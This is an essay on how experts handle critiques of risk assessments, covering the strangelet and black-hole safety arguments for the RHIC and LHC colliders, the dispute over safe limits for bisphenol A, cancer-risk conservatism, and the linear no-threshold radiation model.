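Atomic nuclei are made of up and down quarks. A lump that also contained strange quarks might be more stable, because identical quarks cannot occupy the same state and a third kind makes more low-energy states available. But strange quarks are heavier, so the lump would probably contain slightly fewer of them than of the other two kinds, which would give it a small positive charge. It would then repel other nuclei and stay harmlessly in whatever material it landed in.

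A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and might absorb them, grow and become negative again. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which was planning similar experiments. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), they estimated that the growing strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might eventually turn the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

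In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven panel of Jaffe, Busza and colleagues named four conditions for a catastrophe. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, their stable form would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The panel considered all four unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last two.

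### What the Moon and the stars can rule out

Both groups also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that have been colliding with other nuclei for billions of years. If such collisions made killer strangelets, the damage should be visible.

A rough version of the Moon argument runs as follows. By Jaffe and colleagues' figures, iron nuclei above a certain modest energy have hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times. Impacts equivalent to a RHIC collision need 2,000 times that energy, and their scaling rule makes those rarer by 2,000 to the power 1.7, or about 400,000. That leaves some 2.5 × 10²² of them. RHIC was due to make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If even one in 2.5 × 10²² produced a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would on average have met one already. So the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC is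 at most about

2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 2.5 × 10²² ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²

or one in 120 billion. The panel's most favourable bound was about 2 in 100 billion, which is close. Its other two, based on more pessimistic assumptions about how strangelets form, were 2 in a million and one in 100,000.

Dar and colleagues noticed a weakness in this argument. RHIC's beams collide head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet would probably break up when it hit the next nucleus. The Moon could therefore have survived even if RHIC were dangerous.

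They turned instead to cosmic rays that meet each other head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift with the surrounding gas until it formed a star, then consume the star in something like a supernova. If p is the chance that one collision makes a strangelet, a star like the Sun would collect about 10¹⁶ × p of them. A galaxy of 25 billion stars that each last 10 billion years loses 2.5 stars a year, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. The CERN group allowed strangelets to cause half that number, 0.0025 a year, which gives

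p < 0.0025 ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁻¹⁹

At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the chance of disaster at RHIC is below 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged in their revised report that this argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but decayed before it could reach a star might destroy the Earth and leave no trace in the sky.

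Douglas's point applies to all these calculations. The authors had to decide whether iron was a fair substitute for gold, whose nuclei are more than three times as heavy, and how pessimistic to be about the speed of a strangelet. They had no measurement to show how far their pessimism should go. The bound changes by a factor of 500,000 between the panel's most and least favourable assumptions. To their credit, they published all three results, so readers could at least see how much depended on the choice.

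### Kent's critique

The Cambridge theoretical physicist Adrian Kent set most of these uncertainties aside and asked what the bounds would mean if they were correct. In 1999 the world's population was about six billion. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by each bound:

CERN group: 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 deaths

Brookhaven panel, most conservative: 10⁻⁵ × 6 × 10⁹ = 60,000 deaths

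The journal version of his paper doubled the Brookhaven bound by mistake, which he corrected in 2015. He argued that RHIC would never have received permission if everyone had known that it would kill exactly 120 people. On the usual principle that society should be averse to large losses, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. The bound alone therefore could not show that the risk was negligible.

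Yet the physicists had treated their risk bounds as enough to show that RHIC was safe. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the yearly risk were 2 in a billion, such a run would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. In the first version of its report, as quoted by Kent, the Brookhaven panel described the CERN bound as 100 million times lower than safety required. By that standard, a collider expected to destroy the planet within about five years would have been safe. The panel also wrote that its own weaker bounds, which then went up to one in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error".

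In 2015, Kent offered a guess at how eminent physicists came to write this. If RHIC were almost certain to make a killer strangelet, the Moon should have encountered at least 10,000 of them, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. The Moon's existence therefore looks overwhelmingly reassuring. But if RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of making one, the Moon would have encountered one on average, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%. So the Moon's existence is conclusive evidence against near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a one in 10,000 chance of it.

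He also looked for an existing standard of acceptable risk. British policy on radioactive waste required operators to keep reducing a risk until it fell below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling this from five deaths to six billion gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If future generations count as well, and the Earth could support about 10¹⁷ more lives, the limit drops to 10⁻²². Others had proposed an "asteroid test", under which any artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million.

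| Standard | Highest acceptable chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit for the first bomb tests | 3 × 10⁻⁶, once |
| Asteroid test | about 10⁻⁹ a year |
| Less than one expected death | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in total |
| British radioactive waste policy, scaled up | 10⁻¹⁵ a year |
| The same, counting future generations | 10⁻²² a year |

The CERN group's bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year would meet Compton's standard, but it would narrowly fail the asteroid test and is two million times too high for the scaled-up waste policy. The standards differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, far more than the physicists' bounds do, so whether the bounds looked "safe" depended mainly on the choice of standard, which neither report had defended.

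Each of these standards can be disputed. Kent rejected the asteroid test because an unavoidable danger does not normally justify imposing an avoidable one. He scaled up his own limits from a rule for waste sites, assuming that the rule applies to extinction. Regulators are also not always as strict as that rule. Johnson notes that American agencies often act on a one-in-a-million chance of a single death but have tolerated about one in 10,000 where they thought the benefits justified it.

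### How the physicists and the laboratory responded

In response to Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven panel refined its calculations, which lowered the bounds tenfold, and removed the word "comfortable". In the revised text of 2000, the panel did not try to decide what risk is acceptable and rested the case for safety on theory. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response.

It was also close to what Jeffrey had recommended, which was to give the probabilities and leave the verdict to somebody else. But in the same revised text, the panel still sees "no reason to delay" the collider and maintains that physics excludes a disaster "beyond any reasonable level of concern", a claim that depends on a view of how much concern is reasonable. The panel had stopped making this judgement about its bounds but was still making it about its theoretical arguments.

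Jeffrey's division of labour also requires someone else to make the decision. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the original report. As far as he knew, Brookhaven neither sought fresh authorisation nor drew public attention to the changes, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the unamended version. The panel had corrected its mistake, but the laboratory carried on as before, which is resistance by the definition in the first section. Brookhaven could reasonably have argued that the theoretical case was sufficient and had not changed, but that was not the argument the public had first heard.

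Alvaro De Rújula of CERN, who wrote the supernova paper with two colleagues, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Taken by itself, this remark is a dismissal, since the multiplication is a routine step in risk analysis, but there was a better argument for his side.

### The case for the physicists

The figures of 120 and 60,000 are upper limits. Nobody had estimated that RHIC would kill that many people, and the true risk might have been zero. In *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, the nuclear theorist Kapusta (2008) compares RHIC with a lottery. Somebody eventually wins a lottery, but RHIC might never destroy the Earth, however long it ran. Kapusta is right that the main uncertainty is about the laws of nature. If they rule out killer strangelets, no number of runs will produce one.

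This affects how the risk builds up over time, but it does not reduce the initial risk. Before the first run, a one in 50 million chance that the laws of nature permit a disaster is as bad as the same chance from a throw of dice. Kent accepted that bounds are not estimates. He proposed asking whether people would be happy to go ahead if they knew that the risk equalled the bound. If not, the physicists need evidence beyond the bound.

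Jaffe and colleagues argued that theory alone could exclude a catastrophe, because several independent and robust theoretical arguments would all have to be wrong for one to happen. They added that the loopholes in the Moon and supernova arguments did not make dangerous strangelets more likely. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, agreed that the flaws he had found did not affect the theoretical arguments, which his later paper deliberately did not assess.

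Theoretical arguments give less reassurance if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a physicist gives each of the four conditions one chance in 1,000. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is one in a trillion, and the expected number of deaths is 0.006. But if there is also one chance in a million that physicists have misunderstood quark matter in a way that makes all four true, the expected number of deaths is 6,000. The two cooling pumps raised the same problem of a shared cause, and nobody has records of failed theories from which to estimate its probability here. Jaffe and colleagues themselves warned that physicists could use the underlying theory only imperfectly to predict complex phenomena.

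Still, only a very particular kind of mistake in the theory would allow for a killer strangelet. The theoretical case was good, and Kent's critique gives no reason to think that RHIC was dangerous. It shows that the physicists presented the weaker part of their case as sufficient by itself.

A more general objection is that this way of thinking would forbid almost everything, because nobody can prove that the probability of an invented catastrophe is below 10⁻¹⁵. Kent took this objection seriously and conceded that research has benefits, possibly including a discovery that saves many lives, which might justify some risk. But that is an argument for accepting the risk, whereas the physicists had claimed that it was negligible. He also thought that more theoretical work and a cautious start to the experiments could have greatly lowered the bounds on the risk.

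Price, a philosopher, met the same objection when writing about public debate over AI. His principle, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can ignore it. He grants that this would seem to prohibit anything that someone claims could cause an unlimited disaster. He answers that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of whoever is raising the concern, and that the probabilities experts claim for AI are far from tiny.

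The second answer doesn't help with colliders, where even the critics thought the probability tiny. The first works fairly well. A laboratory needn't spend time on an arbitrary doomsday story from a stranger, but the strangelet scenario came from Wilczek, who called the existence of strangelets a "quite respectable possibility" and then sat on the panel. Relying on expertise keeps the list of dangers short enough to examine. It doesn't settle how much risk to accept once a danger is on the list, and it works badly if all the experts want the experiment to go ahead.

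### The changing argument at the Large Hadron Collider

The dispute moved to CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, and black holes became the main concern. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces the safety argument through several versions. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC could, on certain assumptions. A CERN group concluded in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it.

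CERN commissioned new work that did not rely on black holes evaporating. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that in some scenarios a stable black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth. In the others, they argued, cosmic rays should already have created similar black holes that would have destroyed certain white dwarfs, but astronomers can still see those stars.

Johnson, a lawyer, thinks that when a conclusion stays the same while the reasons for it change, this suggests the research was designed to reach that conclusion. He cites John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the reports and in 2010 called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter, and he added that the community had a right to see CERN demonstrate it.

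The history partly supports both readings. Two of the assurances lost their basis within a few years, so outsiders had good reason to trust the next one less. But when someone challenges evaporation, a careful analyst should assume that black holes do not evaporate and work out what would follow, which is also the kind of worst-case reasoning Kent had recommended.

The argument about strangelets became stronger over the same period. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) used results from RHIC to argue that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to produce strangelets. Higher energies reduce the chance of producing them, and RHIC's debris fitted a model of hot matter that puts tight limits on their production. This was progress, but the evidence came from running the machine whose safety had been in question. Johnson describes the general difficulty as a catch-22, because assessing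 an experiment may require the knowledge that the experiment is meant to provide.

### The shortage of disinterested experts

According to Johnson, all five members of CERN's 2008 safety group were physicists from its own theory division. Mangano was one of them, and Giddings already had a visit to CERN arranged. Recruiting outsiders would have been hard because, by CERN's own account, half the world's particle physicists go there to do research. The American judge Richard Posner pointed out that every member of the Brookhaven panel either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted their results.

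Kapusta defended the panel by saying that, to his knowledge, its two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration and its two theorists had not written a paper together before the report. He added that physicists enjoy attacking each other's calculations, and disclosed that he had recently joined an LHC experiment himself. His defence answers a charge of cronyism better than it answers Posner's charge, because people who have never worked together can still all want the same machine to run.

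However, he was partly right about rivalry. The CERN group exposed the weakness in the Moon argument despite also wanting colliders to run. But rivalry did not expose the mistakes in the claims about "safe" and "comfortable" risks, and the Brookhaven panel had even exaggerated CERN's claim. Kent found those mistakes, and he was not a complete outsider, since CERN helped to fund his work.

Physicists had a reason to be careful, since they would have died with everyone else, but they also had careers at stake. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, jokes that every potential expert witness has a personal stake, either in a career or in not falling into an abyss. These stakes are very unequal. Kent compares a 2 in 100 million risk of death to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. A physicist might reasonably accept that risk for the chance of a great discovery. The other six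 billion people would bear the same risk without the career benefits.

Critics suggested several remedies. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, wanted one team to assess RHIC objectively and another to try its hardest to prove it dangerous. Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid experiments, and Johnson wanted judges to decide. All three proposals would still need particle physicists to explain the physics. Outsiders could more easily judge what risk is acceptable, because they can compare a probability with the standard for a waste site without understanding particle physics. Kent proposed that people with no stake in an experiment should help set the limit well before the experiment is due to start, when the physicists do not yet know whether their own machine will meet it.

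## Standards of evidence and burden of proof in chemical risk

Manufacturers make about 10 million tonnes of bisphenol A (BPA) a year, mostly for hard plastics and the linings of food cans. Small amounts get into food, and BPA weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen. Toxicologists had about a thousand published articles on it by 2008, yet official bodies still disagree widely about how much is safe. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, written for a German research commission on food safety, Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) calculated that the limits European authorities have set since 2006 differ by a factor of 250,000.

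Much of the disagreement about chemical risk comes from rules about which studies count as evidence. Some comes from the burden of proof, the rule for which side must produce evidence and which side wins when evidence is lacking.

### Deriving a safe dose

A tolerable daily intake is the amount of a chemical that a person can swallow every day for life without appreciable risk. To find it, toxicologists feed different doses to groups of rats or mice and look for the highest dose that does no harm. They divide that dose by an uncertainty factor, usually 100, made up of a factor of ten to allow for people being more sensitive than the animals and another ten for some people being more sensitive than others.

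Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, give the first BPA limit from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) as an example. In 2006 its experts decided that 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day did rodents no harm, so the limit was

5 mg ÷ 100 = 0.05 mg, or 50 micrograms per kilogram a day

At a limit of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, an adult weighing 70 kilograms could take in 3.5 milligrams daily. The American limit was the same, but US regulators reached it by dividing the lowest daily dose known to harm animals, 50 milligrams per kilogram, by 1,000.

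The division is easy to check, but it is harder to decide which organs to examine, what changes in them count as harm, and which experiments to admit as evidence.

### The low-dose claim

Frederick vom Saal, a biologist at the University of Missouri, and his colleagues reported enlarged prostates in male mice whose mothers had swallowed 2 or 20 micrograms of BPA per kilogram a day during pregnancy. Both doses were below the official limit.

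One possible explanation is that hormones, according to *The Toxic Origins of Disease* (2007), normally stimulate their receptors at low concentrations but can shut down the same pathway at high ones. Toxicologists call a response that rises and then falls "non-monotonic". Suppose a chemical enlarges an organ at 20 micrograms but has no effect on it at 5,000. A laboratory that tests 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 micrograms will see no enlargement at its lowest dose. If it sees no other harm at that dose and divides it by an uncertainty factor of 100, the limit will be 50 micrograms, more than twice the dose that enlarges the organ. No uncertainty factor can reliably prevent this, because the method assumes that lower doses do less harm.

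Critics of the old limits on BPA did not have to prove that the response to it rises at some doses and falls at others. Earlier studies could also have missed harm at low doses because they never examined the affected organ, and in that case the response may rise steadily with dose.

### What the funding count shows

In *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (2005), vom Saal and Claude Hughes reviewed 115 low-dose animal studies and found that 94 reported effects. In *Low-dose BPA* (2005), vom Saal broke that count down by funding source.

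| Funding | Studies | Reporting a low-dose effect |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 104 | 94 (90%) |
| Chemical industry | 11 | 0 |

If funding made no difference, the chance that all eleven industry studies would be among the 21 that found no effect would be about one in two billion. Something other than luck therefore separated the two groups, but the count can't show what it was.

Suppose BPA did nothing at low doses, and 100 university laboratories each measured 20 outcomes with a 5% false-positive rate. About 64 would find at least one "effect". If all 64 published but only seven of the other 36 did, 90% of the published studies would report harm. Eleven tests too insensitive to detect anything would all find no harm, however harmful BPA was. "Low" was also a broad category that covered any dose below those in regulatory tests, which for BPA meant below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body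 weight a day. People swallow less than a thousandth of a milligram per kilogram a day.

In *Bisphenol A*, vom Saal and Hughes (2006) point out that the American Plastics Council paid for a Harvard report that called the evidence for low-dose effects "very weak" after examining only 19 studies.

### Good Laboratory Practice as a filter

Both EFSA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of official rules on record-keeping, equipment and the care of animals. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) objected to using these rules to decide which studies to trust, in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*. The FDA had introduced the rules in 1978 after investigators found widespread misconduct in commercial laboratories. The worst case was Industrial Bio-Test, whose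 fabricated data cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States. The rules make fraud harder, but a laboratory can follow them and still run a badly designed experiment.

Myers and colleagues argued that four studies of BPA were flawed. Two had included a positive control, a group of animals given a potent oestrogen to show that the test could detect one. These animals showed no effect either, which normally means that the experiment has failed. A third study used a strain of rat that responds only to very high doses of oestrogen. In the fourth, on mice, the untreated animals had prostates over 70% heavier than those in comparable studies, which suggested that the technicians had weighed other tissue as well.

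Rochelle Tyl, who had directed the rat and mouse studies, replied in detail in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies* (Tyl, 2009). She argued that she had used about 30 animals of each sex per dose, while vom Saal's group had reported enlarged prostates from six or seven males per dose. She fed the animals BPA because people swallow it, and the gut and liver inactivate more than 95% of a swallowed dose before it reaches the general circulation. Injection bypasses this process. The prostates of her mice were within the published range for their age. She suggested that vom Saal's mice had small prostates because he housed males in groups, where subordinate animals develop smaller glands.

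Tyl also responded to the criticism about the failed controls. The two laboratories had given their animals the dose of oestrogen that vom Saal recommended, and nobody had ever reproduced the effect he expected from an oral dose. The critics concluded from the failure that the laboratories could not detect oestrogens, while Tyl concluded that the expected effect wasn't real. The failed controls alone could not show who was right.

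vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, were not persuaded about the prostates and added that the chemical industry had funded all of Tyl's BPA research. Her funding was a reason to check her data carefully, but it did not refute her answers.

Tyl had answered the critique on its merits. The agencies' filter is harder to defend, because it let them discount a study without considering whether its result was correct. Vandenberg, Chahoud and colleagues (2010), in *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies*, complained that the filter had left nearly 1,000 BPA studies unused. Tyl herself noted that the large studies regulators prefer are very expensive and that manufacturers typically pay for them. The filter therefore put the burden of proof on people who claimed harm, few of whom could afford the kind of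 study it required.

The FDA later gave more specific reasons, which concerned the studies themselves and which anyone can check. *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* (2024) covers eight animal studies that the FDA reviewed between 2009 and 2013. All eight had reported harm at low doses. The FDA dismissed seven of them, citing unclear methods, fewer than three doses, fewer than ten animals per group and outcomes it did not consider meaningful.

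### CLARITY-BPA

In 2012 the US government tried to break the deadlock with a shared programme called CLARITY-BPA. Its "core study" tested BPA on rats for two years under the standard guidelines. University scientists received animals or tissue from the same colony, raised in the same conditions and given the same doses, and looked for effects that guideline tests don't cover. They didn't know which animals had received which dose.

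The core study's 2018 report found some statistical differences between untreated rats and rats given BPA at doses below 25,000 micrograms per kilogram. These differences did not increase with dose, sometimes appeared at only one low or middle dose, and formed no clear pattern within or across organs. By contrast, a high dose of oestrogen had clear effects in females. According to the report, only some changes at 25,000 micrograms, the highest BPA dose, might be due to BPA.

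Critics read the same data differently. Environmental Health News' *Exposed* lists their complaints, which include possible BPA contamination of the untreated rats and the dismissal of patterns that did not fit older assumptions about dose. The second complaint is central to the dispute because the low-dose theory could predict an isolated effect at one low dose. Discarding such an effect because it does not rise with dose therefore assumes that the theory is wrong. But chance also produces isolated effects when scientists compare many tissues at several doses. Only repeating the experiment could distinguish between these explanations, by showing whether the same effect returned at the same dose.

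### From 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms

EFSA kept its 50-microgram limit for BPA in 2008 and 2010, and again in 2011 after France's food safety agency published reports that seemed to reach different conclusions. In 2015 it cut the limit to 4 micrograms, based on kidney changes in mice, and called the new limit temporary because of uncertainty about other effects. *BPA supplementary statement* (2026), from COT, Britain's official toxicity committee, recounts that a Dutch public health institute soon argued that new immune findings justified another look. EFSA decided in 2016 that those findings were too weak to change the limit but promised to consider them in a full review.

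EFSA published its method for that review in advance, invited comments on it, and admitted studies that had not followed the official guidelines. It based the new limit on an effect found in one of those studies. The offspring of mice that drank water containing BPA while pregnant had more Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. The proportion of these cells in the spleens of female offspring rose from about 1.2% in untreated mice to 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest. Because the response rose with dose, the new limit did not depend on the theory that low doses can have larger effects than high ones.

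EFSA's experts fitted a curve to the data and took a cautious estimate of the dose that raises the proportion by 40%, which was 0.53 micrograms per kilogram. They then converted it to a human dose. A mouse clears BPA much faster than a person does, so a person needs only 0.0155 times the mouse's dose for the same exposure in the blood:

0.53 micrograms × 0.0155 = 0.0082 micrograms, or 8.2 nanograms

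They divided this by 50. That factor combined 2.5 for remaining differences between mice and people, ten for differences among people, and two because other effects might occur at even lower doses:

8.2 ÷ 50 = 0.16, which rounds to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram a day

Four micrograms is 4,000 nanograms, so the cut was 20,000-fold. New measurements of BPA in human blood account for a factor of about four, and almost all the rest comes from basing the limit on a different effect.

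| Year | Body | Limit (nanograms per kg a day) | Effect behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EFSA | 50,000 | Body and organ weights in rodents |
| 2015 | EFSA, temporary | 4,000 | Kidney changes in mice |
| 2021 | EFSA, draft | 0.04 | Immune cells in mice |
| 2023 | EFSA, final | 0.2 | Immune cells in mice |
| 2023 | Germany's risk assessment institute | 200 | Sperm counts in rats |

Adults in Europe consumed roughly 100 to 400 nanograms of bisphenol A per kilogram of body weight a day in their food, and children up to 900, according to estimates based mostly on data from 2008 to 2012. Those amounts were well below the limit set in 2015, but the adult figures are 500 to 2,000 times the limit set in 2023.

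### The German and European objections

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected the new figure. It disputed that the rise in Th17 cells was harmful in itself or relevant to people, and reported that the European Medicines Agency had made essentially the same criticisms. Food Safety Magazine's *EU Considering Bisphenol Ban in Food Packaging* also quotes BfR accusing EFSA of making worst-case assumptions at every step.

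Leist and colleagues argued that the mouse study was useful for suggesting further research but should not be used to set a limit. They objected that the researchers who ran it had not made their raw data available, measured BPA in the offspring or said what feed they used. Standard rodent feed often contains soy compounds that mimic oestrogen and can affect Th17 cells. Nobody had repeated the experiment, and other scientists, including those in CLARITY, had given animals far higher doses without seeing inflammation.

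This objection is stronger against the specific figure of 0.2 nanograms than against a large cut in the limit. EFSA's experts had also found effects on sperm movement, ovarian follicles and uric acid, with reference doses at most about seven times higher than the immune one. Without the immune study, the limit might therefore have been between one and two nanograms, still thousands of times below the 2015 figure. An opponent of that limit would need separate arguments against the studies of these other effects.

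The BfR based its limit on two other rat studies, and the choice of study explains nearly all of its disagreement with EFSA. In one of these studies, the cautious estimate of the dose that lowered sperm counts was 26 micrograms. Multiplying that dose by EFSA's conversion factor for rats, 0.1656, and dividing by 25 gives about 170 nanograms, close to the BfR's limit of 200.

The criticism that the experts relied on worst-case assumptions is not quite fair. After averaging opinions that differed considerably, they estimated a 57 to 73% chance that the most sensitive harmful effect began below 8.2 nanograms. They chose the extra factor of two to reduce that chance to 50%, so the result is a middle estimate. But they admitted that they had not judged any effect likely based on human studies alone.

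In 2008 Myers and colleagues argued that independent replication was a better test of a study than laboratory paperwork. The mouse immune study also failed to meet that standard, although its result supported their side. EFSA and its opponents published their differences and answered each other's arguments, so neither resisted critique in the sense defined in the first section.

In December 2024 the European Commission adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food, with a transition period for most products that ended in July 2026. Some restriction was also defensible under the German limit, because the highest estimates of dietary exposure exceeded it, although actual exposure had probably fallen since those estimates were made. The FDA still permits BPA in can linings and most other food packaging. It stopped allowing BPA in baby bottles in 2012, after manufacturers had given up that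 use.

A ban also shifts the burden of proof to the replacements, which regulators may know less about. The Dutch institute that called for a review in Europe acknowledged that most of the alternatives it listed lacked proper toxicity data.

### The charge that assessors exaggerate

Other critics think regulators are far too ready to see danger. In *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991), Richard Belzer, a White House budget office economist, criticised American cancer assessments. By his account, assessors picked the species, strain and sex that developed the most tumours and gave the animals the highest dose they could tolerate. They converted the results to humans with a formula that gave risks 7 to 12 times higher than the main alternative. They then assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, even though two thirds of the chemicals that cause tumours at the highest dose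 no longer do so at half of it. Belzer argued that the resulting estimates often exceeded the average person's risk by orders of magnitude and led the government to spend money on trivial dangers.

He also complained about the burden of proof. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had moved to ban Alar, a chemical used on growing plants, because of one positive animal test, although three good studies had found no significant effect. He wrote that after one positive result, the other side has to prove there is no effect, which is logically impossible.

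Negative tests are treated with suspicion for a reason. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 6%. Assessors use high doses because they cannot afford to test the thousands of animals needed to detect a small risk directly. But a run of negative studies does set an upper limit on the risk, and a rule that gave them no weight would be as arbitrary as the laboratory-practice filter.

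The risk researcher Adam Finkel had answered an earlier version of this charge in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), which disputed the claim that cautious steps multiply into absurdly high estimates. Finkel calculated that when an assessor multiplies three typical estimates, each with a 5% chance of being too low, the product has about a one in 500 chance of being too low. Critics had put the chance for five such estimates at 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million, but that is the chance that all five are too low together. The product can also be too low when one estimate falls badly short and the others are only slightly high.

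His comparison exaggerates the critics' mistake because it compares a result for three estimates with theirs for five. Their shortcut gives one in 8,000 for three estimates, and his method gives about one in 8,500 for five. He was right about the error, but the product of the estimates is still very cautious.

Finkel had a better argument against relying on the middle estimate, which concerned averages. Suppose the middle estimate is ten deaths, uncertain by a factor of 25 either way. The possible values above ten stretch much further than those below it, pulling the average up to about 36. The "best" estimate of ten would therefore mislead a government that wants to know the expected number of deaths. Finkel added that choosing a figure with a 5% chance of being too low amounts to treating an underestimate as nineteen times as bad as an overestimate. Choosing the middle figure treats them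 as equally bad, which is also a value judgement, so the problem of inductive risk remains.

Assessments also leave out factors that would raise the estimated risk. They have usually assumed that everyone is equally susceptible to a carcinogen, while Finkel's work suggested that one person in twenty might be 25 times more susceptible than average. Removing the cautious assumptions without filling these gaps could make the overall estimate less accurate. He therefore wanted those proposing a change to bear the burden of proving that it improves the overall estimate.

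Finkel conceded part of the charge, agreeing that cautious assumptions exaggerate some risks more than others and so can lead to the wrong ranking. Finkel also conceded that a policy of always using the most alarming animal test gives a company no reason to pay for another one. These concessions support Belzer's complaint about priorities better than Belzer's own argument about totals does.

### Radiation and the straight line to zero

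Regulators make a similar assumption about radiation. Under the linear no-threshold model, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to zero. Critics think the body repairs the damage from small doses and that radiation below some threshold does no harm.

Suppose that a dose of 100 millisieverts, the unit regulators use for radiation exposure, gives one person in 100 cancer. If risk is proportional to dose, giving one millisievert each to a million people causes 100 cancers. If there is a threshold below which radiation is harmless, it may cause none. By Belzer's figure of one in four, about 250,000 of those people would get cancer anyway, and chance alone would move that total by about 400 in either direction, so no study of the million could detect the extra 100. Stewart's work on prenatal X-rays provides evidence at somewhat higher doses, against a threshold above about 20 millisieverts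 for a fetus, but at one millisievert the answer depends heavily on who has to prove what.

In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk because it found that the evidence did not justify a change. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that called the model flawed and told the NRC to reconsider it, along with the linked rule that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The order gave the agency until November 2026 to finish revising its regulations. The Department of Energy moved to drop the rule at its own sites in January 2026. The order may lead to a better standard, since critics have respectable arguments about cell repair, but it reversed the burden of proof without new evidence that could settle the question.

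### Whether both kinds of critic meet the same obstacles

Critics who thought officials overstated a chemical's risk and critics who thought they understated it both found that a default rule had decided much of the argument in advance. In Belzer's account of Alar, one positive cancer test outweighed three negative ones. With BPA, a few negative studies outweighed hundreds of positive ones. Both sides were also partly right to accuse officials of passing off policy choices as science.

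The critics had different resources. Finkel noted that American agencies had little money to retest chemicals they had already assessed, so they relied largely on companies and academics for new data. Industry researchers developed a new model of how the body handles methylene chloride, a solvent, and argued that it justified cutting the chemical's estimated cancer potency by a factor of 144. The EPA cut it by a factor of 8.8. Two government scientists then varied the model's 46 biological inputs within plausible ranges and found more than a 5% chance that the original estimate had been too low. The low-dose researchers had plenty of grants and publications but few studies of the type regulators required, and EFSA fully considered their evidence only after changing its rules.

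Officials have to act on incomplete evidence, so using a default is not necessarily resistance. It becomes resistance if agencies refuse to say what evidence would overturn the default, or require evidence that no affordable study could provide. Leist and colleagues suggest that agencies should be able to commission a decisive experiment when studies conflict, which most European regulators cannot do now. They also recommend repeating the mouse immune study with higher doses. CLARITY's history suggests that sharing animals and doses will not be enough to settle the dispute. The two sides would also need to agree beforehand whether a rise in Th17 cells counts as harm if the mice never develop inflammation.

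## Commitment to a method in safety engineering

Professions sometimes keep a method after a critic has shown a serious flaw in it, even when they have no accident to explain away. In 1986 an experiment refuted a key assumption behind N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and a vote among the versions masks errors, but aircraft makers kept using forms of it. In 2008 a risk analyst proved that risk matrices, the coloured grids found in many safety manuals, can rank dangers less accurately than chance, but official standards still require them.

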